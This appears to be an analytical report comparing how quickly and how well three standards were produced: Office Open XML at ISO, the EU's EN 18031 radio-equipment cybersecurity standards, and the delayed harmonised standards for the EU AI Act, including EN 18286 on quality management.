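Microsoft was slow to adopt Strict. Office 2007 predated the ISO text and did not match it, as Betanews reported in *Office 2007 no longer measures up to OXML standard, says consultant*. Office 2010 could open Strict files but not save them. Office 2013 was the first version that could do both, about four years after the standard's publication. Strict was still not the default .docx format in that version, and Microsoft's *File format reference for Word 2013, PowerPoint 2013, and Excel 2013* lists it as a separate option.

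Microsoft explained that it had settled its plans for Office 2010 by the time of the Geneva meeting, and that customers needed to exchange files with people using older versions. It also cited the standard's wording, which says that new documents "should not" use the old features. This is a recommendation, and the standard does not define "new document".

Microsoft was right about the wording. The national bodies had accepted the old features on the understanding that they were temporary, but had not made this a requirement. They could have written that software "shall not" save a document in Transitional unless it was converted from an older file. It is hard to know whether haste explains the omission, since Microsoft would have resisted such a clause in a slow committee too.

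In 2014, *Complex singularity vs. openness*, an article on the European Commission's Joinup website, still criticized Office Open XML for having three incompatible versions: Ecma's original, Transitional and Strict. The transitional features were meant to be temporary, but ISO was still updating the part of the standard that contains them in 2026, when its fifth edition was in the final approval phase.

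### The defence

Supporters of the standard argued that billions of Microsoft Office documents already existed and that people would keep producing them whatever ISO decided. They said an imperfect description of the format was better than none, especially for archives that need to open files decades later. Archives did benefit, and the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, which helps the library plan its digital collections, bases its account of .docx on the ISO standard.

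Ecma had already published a description of the format before ISO and IEC received it, so the international process mostly added repairs. A longer review would probably have produced more of them. South Africa and Venezuela proposed changing the title to "Converting legacy Microsoft documents to Office Open XML", which would have kept the standard's value for archives while making clear that it was not meant to compete with OpenDocument.

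According to Microsoft's *Ecma posts next set of Open XML dispositions for review* (2007), Ecma's former head, Jan van den Beld, defended the draft's quality by arguing that the number of comments was normal, at one for every four to six pages. That rate fits the 1,027 distinct responses, about one per six pages, but the full 3,522 comments amount to more than one for every two pages. The larger figure is misleading because it includes duplicates, but even a normal rate of errors is still a problem when a five-day meeting has to deal with a 6,000-page text.

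### How far the case applies to AI

Microsoft could fix the Word 95 clause quickly because its own software already implemented the behavior the clause referred to. The term "appropriate robustness" can't be clarified the same way, because no company has a program that defines it.

Errors were also easy to find, as with other data standards. Brown and a Danish expert, Jesper Lund Stocholm, each wrote a simple program to check files against the standard, and these programs found faults in files from a test version of Office 2010. Because Office dominated its market, the format was certain to have users, unlike most AI standards.

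The problem of review applies more directly to AI standards. A long or disputed draft attracts more comments, but the deadline stays the same, so a committee will be tempted to approve changes in blocks. ISO and IEC have since improved their rules on this. Under the new adoption process, the September 2007 comments would have sent Office Open XML to the ordinary process or ended the attempt to standardize it.

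### The four measures

Office Open XML took 23 months from Ecma's submission to publication, or about 35 months including Ecma's own work. That is not especially short, though the failed ballot accounts for much of it. The process was rushed in that reviewers had little time for each page.

Most of the text is far more testable than a typical requirement on AI risk, and the failed ballot made it even more testable. But the contradictions and the unenforceable limit on Transitional make parts of it harder to test.

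**Overlap.** It directly overlaps ISO/IEC 26300.

People use the Transitional variant whenever they save an ordinary Word file, but much more because of Microsoft's market share than because of ISO's approval. There is evidence that software supports Strict, the variant that the national bodies wanted, but little evidence of everyday use.

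## Europe's cybersecurity standards for radio equipment

The European Commission can cite a harmonised standard but deny legal effect to particular clauses. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, a three-part standard on the cybersecurity of connected devices such as baby monitors and fitness watches. National bodies had less choice in their final vote on Office Open XML, when they could only accept or reject the whole text.

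EN 18031 supports the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU law on products that use radio, including Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. In 2021 the Commission adopted a delegated act, a supplementary law, that brought three of the directive's duties into force for connected devices. Part 1 of the standard covers harm to networks, part 2 covers personal data and privacy, and part 3 covers fraud.

A manufacturer that follows a cited standard can assess its own product and declare that it complies. Otherwise it has to hire a notified body, which is a government-approved outside assessor. Standards expert Adam Leon Smith points out that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for this expense until EN 18031 was cited.

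### Fourteen months to write three standards

The tech industry group DIGITALEUROPE objected to the timetable before the act was final. Its *Response to draft Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/53/EU* (2021) quoted warnings from the European standards bodies that they could not deliver the standards in 24 months. The group asked for the duties to start 42 months after the act entered into force, and said manufacturers would need at least 18 months after citation to adapt their products.

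The Commission allowed 30 months, then took six of them to send its request for standards. This left CEN and CENELEC less than 14 months to write all three parts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | The Commission adopts the delegated act |
| 1 February 2022 | The act enters into force, with duties to start on 1 August 2024 |
| 5 August 2022 | The Commission requests standards by 30 September 2023 |
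| 20 July 2023 | The Commission postpones the duties by a year |
| August 2023 | The draft goes to public enquiry, and the Commission amends its request |
| 30 June 2024 | New deadline for the standards |
| 14 August 2024 | CEN and CENELEC publish all three parts |
| 30 January 2025 | The Commission cites them with restrictions |
| 1 August 2025 | The duties begin |

In April 2023 Euralarm, a trade association for the security industry, called the drafting "extremely fast" but still wanted a postponement (Euro Security, *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA*, 2023). CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine more months. The European Commission agreed, explaining in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) that complying without standards would be "very cumbersome". According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum (2023), some respondents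 to its consultation objected that insecure devices needed urgent action, while others wanted a longer delay.

In the end, the duties began 42 months after the act entered into force, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked in 2021. The short deadline may have made the committee work faster, but it did not protect consumers any sooner than the industry's timetable would have. Manufacturers got only six months between citation and the start of the duties, a third of what DIGITALEUROPE said they needed.

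EN 18031 was still quick for a harmonised standard. It took two years from request to publication and less than six months from publication to citation, both well under the 2024 averages.

### How a device passes

Part 2 of CEN's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024) is more than 200 pages long, mostly because each requirement comes with instructions for assessing it. The manufacturer first lists what needs protection, such as a user's location data. It then works through a decision tree of yes-or-no questions to determine whether the requirement applies and whether the device meets it, justifying each answer as required.

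As CEN explains in part 1, an assessor checks these justifications, looks for anything the manufacturer left out, and tests whether the protection works. For example, a network scan might reveal an undeclared connection. Each check ends in a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "not applicable".

The standards can be very exact. For example, they require that a device install only genuine, unaltered software updates. If the device relies on digital signatures, the tester tries four bad updates: one with no signature, one with a modified signature, one altered after it was signed, and one signed by someone without authority. The device fails if it installs any of them, so two competent laboratories should rarely disagree about the result.

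The password requirement is less exact. A factory password must be unique to each device and "follow best practice concerning strength", unless the user must change it by first use. The standard defines best practice as measures that "have been shown to provide appropriate security" for the use in question. That definition gives no minimum length. The practical test only compares the password with the manufacturer's own description. A device with a weak six-digit code would pass that test if the manufacturer had described the code accurately, although an assessor could still reject the justification for it.

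### The four restrictions

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) attached four restrictions to the citation.

One restriction removes the presumption of conformity from the "rationale" and "guidance" sections in all three parts of the standard. The Commission explained that these sections contain reasons and examples, not specifications. It added that the guidance refers to documents from national standards organisations, which harmonised standards should not normally turn into requirements. As a result, manufacturers who follow the guidance on which documents to consult about strong passwords now get no legal protection for doing so.

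The password restriction applies to clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, again in all three parts. Each clause has a note that reads, "The user can choose to not use any password." The Commission concluded that this does not address the risk of unauthorised access. A device that lets its user go without a password therefore loses the presumption of conformity.

Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 of part 2, which cover children's toys and childcare equipment, allow several kinds of access control, including one in which the operating system or an administrator decides who gets access. The Commission warned that some of these might be incompatible with parental control, so the presumption of conformity does not apply if a parent or guardian cannot control access. For toys, the standard already required that an "authorized entity" be able to restrict a child's access, but the explanation that this usually means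 a parent appeared only in the guidance. The requirements for adjustable controls did not cover childcare equipment, so for a baby monitor the Commission's condition adds something these clauses lacked.

The last restriction concerns clause 6.3.2.4 of part 3, which covers updates to devices that handle money. It accepts digital signatures, a secure connection to the source of the update, access control with a check that the file is unaltered, or some other method. The Commission considered none of these sufficient alone for financial assets. Part 2 accepts the same methods for personal data, but the Commission did not restrict them there.

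A manufacturer can design a product to avoid the restrictions on passwords and parental controls, but not the one on updates. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* states that a product covered by the update clause needs outside assessment "regardless of the design". That includes a product that combines signatures with a secure connection, even though the Commission objected to using one method alone.

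### A fitness watch with a "Skip" button

Suppose a company makes a fitness watch that connects to the internet through a phone and records its owner's heart rate. Parts 1 and 2 apply. The owner has to choose a PIN, which counts as a password, before using the watch. The company runs the tests, keeps the records and declares that the watch complies, without an outside assessor.

The company then finds that customers dislike choosing a PIN, so it adds a "Skip" button. A note in the standard allows this, but the watch loses the presumption of conformity for passwords. The company must now pay a notified body to examine the watch, and the notified body might refuse to certify it. If the company removes the button, it can assess the watch itself again.

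A year later the company adds payments to the watch, so part 3 now applies. The watch still requires a PIN, and its update software still rejects all four bad updates, but the company needs a notified body anyway. According to the Commission's guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do this work.

### Citing a flawed standard

In July 2024, the testing company Kiwa reported that national bodies had approved EN 18031 despite a negative assessment from the consultants who check harmonised standards for the Commission. Kiwa's *EN 18031 Standard Wins Formal Vote despite failing HAS Assessment* predicted that the Commission would not cite the standard until changes made it clearer when the requirements applied and how to test them. *Cybersecurity in Europe* (2025), a presentation by the testing company Nemko, said the consultants had suggested a "significant remake".

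The remake did not happen, and by January 2025 the duties were six months away and manufacturers were pressing for a decision. A week before the citation appeared, LightingEurope's *Radio Equipment Directive* (2025), a statement from the lighting industry, urged the Commission to move faster. If the Commission had refused to cite the standard, every product in scope would have needed outside assessment, and the association of notified bodies had warned in 2021 that its members would struggle to assess so many. If the Commission had cited the standard without restrictions, devices with no password would have been presumed to comply with the law.

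The restrictions were a sensible solution because they kept self-assessment available for many products and closed some serious gaps within days of the decision. The Commission wrote its conditions into law, which made them firmer than the informal understanding about old features in Office Open XML.

A restriction can only take something away from a standard, so the Commission could not use one to add a minimum password length or write a better test for payment devices. For those devices, it set aside a test that laboratories could repeat, so each notified body now has to judge what is secure enough, which is stricter but may be less consistent. The restrictions also did little to address the consultants' complaint about testability, because "best practice" is still in the text.

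### After the duties began

Even before August 2025, Nemko found that uncertainty about how to interpret the standard led many manufacturers to use a notified body. Nemko has an interest in saying this because it sells the service, but a cautious manufacturer could easily prefer a certificate to relying on its own interpretation of the 200-page standard.

Assessors added the restrictions to their procedures. A September 2025 checklist for notified bodies from NIST, the US standards agency, includes them and treats outside assessment as necessary wherever a restriction applies (NIST, 2025). There is much less evidence of enforcement against manufacturers, and it is unclear how many products rely on self-assessment.

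There is also little sign of a revision. The European Commission amended its list of cited standards in August and December 2025, but both amendments concerned other equipment. In Compliance Magazine's *RED's Cybersecurity Requirements Update* still treated the 2024 edition as current in March 2026.

One reason not to revise EN 18031 is that a broader law will soon take over. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including software, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. In December 2025 the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) reported the repeal of the delegated act behind EN 18031, because the new law covers the same duties. If the handover happens when the new law's main duties start, EN 18031 will have supported binding duties for about 28 months, only slightly longer than it took to write.

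### Principles first under the Cyber Resilience Act

In February 2025, the European Commission asked for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. The first was published 21 months later, on 18 November 2026. According to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its support, and applies to products as different as door locks, routers and web browsers. More than 30 other standards are in preparation, including some with detailed requirements for particular types of product. A working group's *Summary of European Commission implementing decision of a standardisation request* gives 30 August 2026 as the deadline for the general standards, so the first was about 11 weeks late.

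EN 18031 began with pass-or-fail tests, while this programme begins with principles. That division of the work is reasonable, but principles are easier to agree on. The arguments about passwords and updates are likely to recur over the product standards. A manufacturer of smart locks has about 13 months left before it must comply.

### Haste, disagreement or law

Some of EN 18031's faults look like the result of haste. In part 2, one test of parental controls in toys refers the assessor to the documents for a different requirement, and two consecutive subclauses on passwords have the same number. Another careful reading should have caught both. The clause on updates may be another example. Part 3 repeats the methods in part 2, although protecting money calls for different measures from protecting personal data such as step counts. But the committee may have thought that signatures were good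 enough for payments, and the Commission did not explain in detail why they are not.

Haste is a less likely explanation for the password note, which appears under both password clauses in all three parts and could have been deleted in a few minutes. The committee probably wanted to leave the choice to users, and the Commission disagreed. Another year of drafting might not have resolved that disagreement.

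The restriction on rationale and guidance came from the Commission's reading of the law. In the 2016 *James Elliott* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the Commission then tightened its checks on them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) attributes significant delays to these checks. For the radio equipment standards, the Commission's reading did little harm, because the restriction does not require any manufacturer to get an outside assessment.

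Haste therefore explains the standard's smaller faults better than its most important one. It probably had more effect on how the faults were handled. The legal duties were due to apply so soon that there was no time to send the standard back, so the Commission left the text unchanged and removed the presumption of conformity from the faulty parts. Immature science is a weak excuse for the faults, since engineers have tested passwords and digital signatures for decades.

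### The four measures

EN 18031 took 24 months from the Commission's request to publication, and almost 30 to citation. When the request came, the standards bodies had already been discussing the subject with the Commission since at least February 2021.

The standard is highly testable where it gives step-by-step tests, as it does for signed updates, but much less so where the verdict depends on "best practice". For updates to payment devices, the restriction leaves manufacturers without a test they can rely on.

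Nemko found much overlap between the three parts, and a watch that takes payments has to meet all of them. Annexes also map the requirements to ETSI EN 303 645, an existing security standard for consumer devices. This mapping helps manufacturers reuse evidence, but it also shows that the two overlap substantially. The planned repeal should prevent lasting duplication with the Cyber Resilience Act.

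Manufacturers have a strong reason to use the standard, because it is their only route to self-assessment and notified bodies also use it. It is much less clear how many products comply.

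## The EU AI Act standards: deadlines, delay and shortened procedure

The European Commission initially gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months to write standards for the AI Act, about as long as EN 18031 took. The first standard took 38 months, and there is no sign yet of a second. Meanwhile, the standards bodies shortened their procedure and the EU postponed part of the law.

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are safety components in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and run a quality management system, and the standards are supposed to explain how.

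### How the deadlines slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and sets a new deadline of August 2026 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a shortened procedure |
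| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286, on quality management, goes to public enquiry |
| January 2026 | The draft fails its enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote on the revised text closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | A new regulation postpones the high-risk duties |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

The deadlines come from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the secretariat of JTC 21. The first deadline was never realistic, because the Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, so the experts spent most of the allotted time working from a law that could still change. Even with a finished law, 23 months would have been short, since harmonised standards written from scratch took an average of 37 months in 2024. EN 18286 was late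 by the Commission's timetable but took about as long as such standards usually do.

The August 2026 deadline was too late, because the main high-risk duties were due to start in the same month. A standard would have had no legal effect until the Commission cited it, which took an average of 14 months in 2024. Even if JTC 21 had met the deadline, companies would probably have had to comply before they could rely on the standards.

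The secretariat told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that many of the experts were new to drafting standards, and that consensus among so many interests took time. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and that they have argued about working methods, participation rules and governance as well as technical questions.

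This sounds like the Internet Engineering Task Force in the 1990s. But JTC 21's work seems to have no equivalent of the control documents Simcoe used there, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from companies protecting their interests.

Some of the extra time was clearly needed to fix the drafts. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed every draft using the checklist written for the consultants who normally assess harmonised standards. Its criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. The Commission later reported that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. If CEN and CENELEC had met the April deadline, they would probably have published standards with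 many of these faults.

### The October 2025 measures

By late 2025, CEN and CENELEC themselves were using the phrase "long-overdue" in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The Commission had urged them to act, and their technical boards, which oversee all their standards work, acted twice within three weeks.

On 30 September the boards stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that the pause would last until the requested standards had completed their enquiries and the working groups had dealt with the comments. This was the least controversial step because it only delayed other work.

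The measures of 14–16 October changed how JTC 21 would finish six of its most delayed drafts. Ordinarily, a working group discusses the text, the project's editor proposes an answer to each comment, and experts who disagree can ask the group to reconsider. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the six drafts instead. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments", and each draft would go to public enquiry as usual.

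The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it is supposed to start preparing immediately after publication.

This goes further than the procedure that CEN and CENELEC will introduce for other standards in 2027, which keeps the formal vote if the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. Suppose a draft AI standard requires testing on a "suitable" number of cases, and several countries comment that it should specify the number. If the enquiry is positive, the standard is published with "suitable" still in it. The number can only be added in a second edition, which needs its own enquiry and citation. In the meantime, the Commission could only restrict the clause, as it did with parts of EN 18031.

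National bodies can still vote against the whole draft, and the October measures give them more reason to. Under the ordinary rules, a country with one serious objection might approve a draft, trusting the committee to fix the problem before the final vote. If a positive enquiry means nobody will fix it for years, voting no is safer. The shortened procedure could therefore cause more enquiries to fail, losing some of the time it was meant to save.

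According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several of the projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC to object to the drafting groups. They argued that giving the most delayed standards to handpicked experts went against the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, and they asked for the consensus process to be restored.

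CEN and CENELEC defended the decision in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said the small group would help with "technical consolidation". They also said the process would stay open, with working groups seeing every draft and anyone still able to comment through their national body during the enquiry. ETUC reported that the chair of JTC 21 also drew up an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns.

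This answers a complaint about public access better than it answers the project leaders' complaint, which was about who would decide on the text before the enquiry. A working group has less power if it can only comment on a finished draft than if it writes the draft.

The change may have been milder in practice than it sounded. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes editors answering comments on two trustworthiness drafts, experts asking for reconsideration, and a final working group version going to the Commission. It also mentions a three-day workshop in Delft on the bias and data drafts. This looks much like the ordinary process. But CEN and CENELEC did not name the six delayed drafts in their statement, so it is hard to tell how much the small groups wrote.

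### EN 18286 fails its enquiry

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers. It was the most advanced draft. Its working group unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) shows that the draft went to enquiry on 30 October, seven weeks behind schedule.

The enquiry closed in late January, and the draft did not pass. Too few national members voted for it, and it also fell short when the votes were weighted by population. ETUC reported that the draft received 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to discuss the answers that experts still disputed.

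That was a much better use of five days than the Geneva meeting on Office Open XML, and this time national bodies had a complete revised text to vote on. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of that month.

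National bodies rejected a text on which the experts had agreed unanimously. The two groups may have read it differently, because the experts had been working on it for a long time and people who write a clause usually know what they mean by it. An enquiry brings in readers who have only the text to go on, which makes them more like the companies and assessors who will have to use it.

The number of comments is weaker evidence of poor quality than the failed vote. Many of the 1,288 comments may be duplicates, as many were for Office Open XML. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many comments concerned vague requirements rather than punctuation. Some countries may also have voted no because a positive result would have postponed their corrections to the next version. If so, the October measures contributed to the revision they were meant to avoid.

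Still, the ordinary stages stopped a text that too many national bodies considered unready, and they added fairly little delay. Adoption came about five and a half months after the enquiry ended. After a positive enquiry, CEN and CENELEC might have published the draft in a month or two, so the shortcut would have saved perhaps four months. Most of the delay came earlier: 29 of the 38 months had passed before the enquiry began, which fits the IEC's experience in 1994.

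The Commission then moved unusually fast. Its Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave the standard legal effect on 14 October, three months after adoption. One likely reason is that the Commission chose to assess the AI standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The seven had been pointing out problems for years.

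Early advice probably prevents a lot of faults, but it also means that the Commission's staff judge texts they helped to shape, though not draft. The consultants who gave EN 18031 a negative assessment were less involved in the text they judged, and it's unclear whether officials under pressure to deliver the AI standards would be as blunt.

### Where the other drafts stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted the October measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The table shows the latest known stage of each draft, but the information for several drafts is some months old. The February 2026 entries come from ETUC.

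| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026, and German comments closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission for review in February 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
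| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under revision in February 2026, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Under revision in February 2026, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, led by ISO and IEC | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Approved with comments by February 2026 |
| Not yet numbered | Computer vision | Committee draft expected in November 2025 |
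| Not yet numbered | Conformity assessment | In development in September 2025 |

Some of these drafts are very late. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 12 February 2025 as the deadline for sending that draft to enquiry, so it was more than 15 months late. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity draft was just over eight months late.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters most because several other standards depend on it. The working group finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but the enquiry draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May. The Finnish standards body took comments from 10 May to 9 July, according to its page for CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026). The German standards body, DIN, withdrew its English-only June edition, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and replaced it with a German and English edition, also titled *AI Risk Management*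 (2026). DIN took comments on the bilingual edition from 11 September to 11 November.

The German dates suggest that the European enquiry closed in November at the earliest. No result seems to be public yet for this draft or for the two others that went to enquiry in May. Even if national bodies approved prEN 18228 and it skips the formal vote, it would have to move very quickly to be published by the end of the year.

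### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that their start would depend on the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. This would have given anyone who disliked the law a reason to delay the standards. Unlike the firms in Farrell and Simcoe's model, a company that could postpone its legal duties by holding out in committee would have little reason to give in.

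The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

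Fixed dates remove the direct reward for delay, but some reward may remain. The EU had already postponed the duties for radio equipment by a year because the standards were late, and has now done something similar for AI. Committee members may reasonably expect another postponement.

The delay weakens protection for longer than 16 months, because existing systems get a grace period. If a provider has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches a job applicant screening program in November 2027 could still sell it in 2030 without meeting the duties. Under the old dates, the program would have had to comply from launch. Most AI products change often, so many exemptions will be short, but the rule also gives providers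 a reason not to improve old systems.

Slow drafting was only part of the problem. The regulation's preamble also cites delays by member states in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires, which would have caused trouble even if the standards had arrived on time. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

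The case for waiting was also weaker than it had been for radio equipment, where manufacturers without a cited standard faced a shortage of outside assessors. Among the AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor. Other providers assess themselves with or without a standard. They would have faced more uncertainty and higher costs in August 2026, but they wouldn't have had to wait for a certificate.

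A law that each company interprets for itself may not protect people well. With no agreed test, a provider could have claimed on almost any evidence to meet the requirement for appropriate accuracy, and new authorities would have struggled to prove otherwise. Some delay was probably justified, but the need for 16 months is more doubtful, since the first standard was cited only ten weeks after the original date.

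The new dates could still be tight. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to citation. If prEN 18228 takes as long, counting from 11 November, the Commission will cite it in late July 2027. Companies would then have about four months to adapt before the duties start, compared with six for EN 18031. A positive enquiry would give them more time, but if citation took the average 14 months, it would come after the duties start.

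Regulation 2026/1744 also adds to the workload, because the Commission is to request further standards "without undue delay" for companies that have to meet both the AI Act and an existing product law. These standards are supposed to build on the AI standards cited in the Official Journal, so committees can't finish them until JTC 21 has finished its own. The duties for AI in products start in August 2028, which leaves little time for a second round of drafting.

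### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The process drew complaints about more than its speed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wanted to know who was writing the standards. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in late August that it did not hold these documents.

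By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The European Ombudsman summarised the complaint as alleging that the Commission had not ensured that the process was inclusive, transparent and accountable, and that big technology companies dominated it. The group complained on 16 July 2025 and the inquiry began on 26 September, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026).

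In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the ruling applies only once the Commission has cited a standard. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The standards bodies' code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

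The commercial argument is somewhat convincing for drafts, since DIN sells its edition of prEN 18228 for 173.40 euros, but much less so for agendas and membership lists, which nobody buys.

The Commission addressed the influence of big companies by citing a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, a high rate, but adds that the sample may not be representative. "Independent" can also mislead when it describes a consultant with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients, and without that information the survey can't establish how much influence big companies have.

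The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the level of transparency. In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (30 April 2026), she praised the Commission's detailed reply but noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has the legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

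The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards, but the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

Publishing minutes and affiliations would take very little time, so it would delay the standards less than another round of comments would. It would also make shortcuts easier to judge. If the October measures gave a few experts more control over six drafts, it matters who those experts were and who employed them. If the comments on EN 18286 were public, anyone could see what problems commenters had found during the failed enquiry.

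### Drafting time and use

EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's first request to adoption, and almost 41 to citation. Work was already well under way when the request was amended in 2025, so counting from the amended request, which would give little more than a year, would be misleading. Experts are still working on prEN 18228 and the other unfinished drafts 43 months after the first request. All of these standards have been slow to develop, though their deadlines have been rushed throughout.

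There is no real evidence yet that companies are using EN 18286. The Commission cited it less than two months ago, and nobody has to comply with the duties it supports until December 2027. Large providers will probably adopt it, since it is the easiest way to show that their quality management is good enough. Demand from smaller firms may be weaker because Regulation 2026/1744 lets all small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up most companies in the EU, use a simplified quality management system. The AI Act originally gave only the smallest companies that option.

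## What the EU AI Act standards require

A company that adopts EN 18286 mostly has to document how it develops and monitors its AI systems, then prove that it follows those procedures. The consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts worked on the standard, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as a way to turn legal duties into practical processes that assessors can verify. However, an assessor can confirm that a company followed its process without finding out whether the resulting system is any good.

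### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. The table covers the main clauses of the October 2025 draft, which failed its enquiry. That draft is freely available, while the final edition must be bought. JTC 21 revised the text before the final edition, so some clauses have probably changed.

| Clause | What the provider must do | What assessors could easily agree on | What they might dispute |
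|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 Compliance strategy | Choose a way to meet each legal requirement: a harmonised standard, a Commission specification, another standard or its own solution | Whether it recorded a choice | Whether the evidence for its own solution is good enough |
| 5 Management | Adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities | Whether a named role approves risk controls | Whether managers take the policy seriously |
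| 7.2 Competence | Employ people with suitable education, training or experience | Whether it keeps records of this | How much training is enough |
| 8.3 Design | Translate the law into requirements for the system | Whether it documented them | Whether they are complete |
| 8.4 Testing | Write test plans with limits for accepting the results | Whether the system met the limits | Whether the limits are strict enough |
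| 8.5 Data | Set procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and deleting data | Whether the procedures exist | Whether they are proportionate to the risk |
| 9.1 Deployment | Make each version traceable to its documents and buyers | Almost everything | Very little |
| 9.4 Monitoring | Collect and review experience until the system is no longer in use | Whether it does so | How much monitoring is proportionate |
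| 9.5 Serious incidents | Report to the authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days | How many days it took from a given date | Which date to count from |
| 10.2 Review | Review the quality management system at planned intervals | Whether the reviews took place | How long the intervals should be |

Clause 8.4 matters most for safety. It requires the provider's test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" and to describe the conditions so that others can repeat the test. But the provider chooses the limits, so the maker of a pneumonia detector could require it to catch only 60% of cases. An assessor could object, because the plan must also suit the system's purpose and follow best practices, but would then have to show that 60% falls short of best practice.

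Under clause 8.3, a provider's requirements for its own system must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Quite a few of the draft's own clauses would not meet these criteria.

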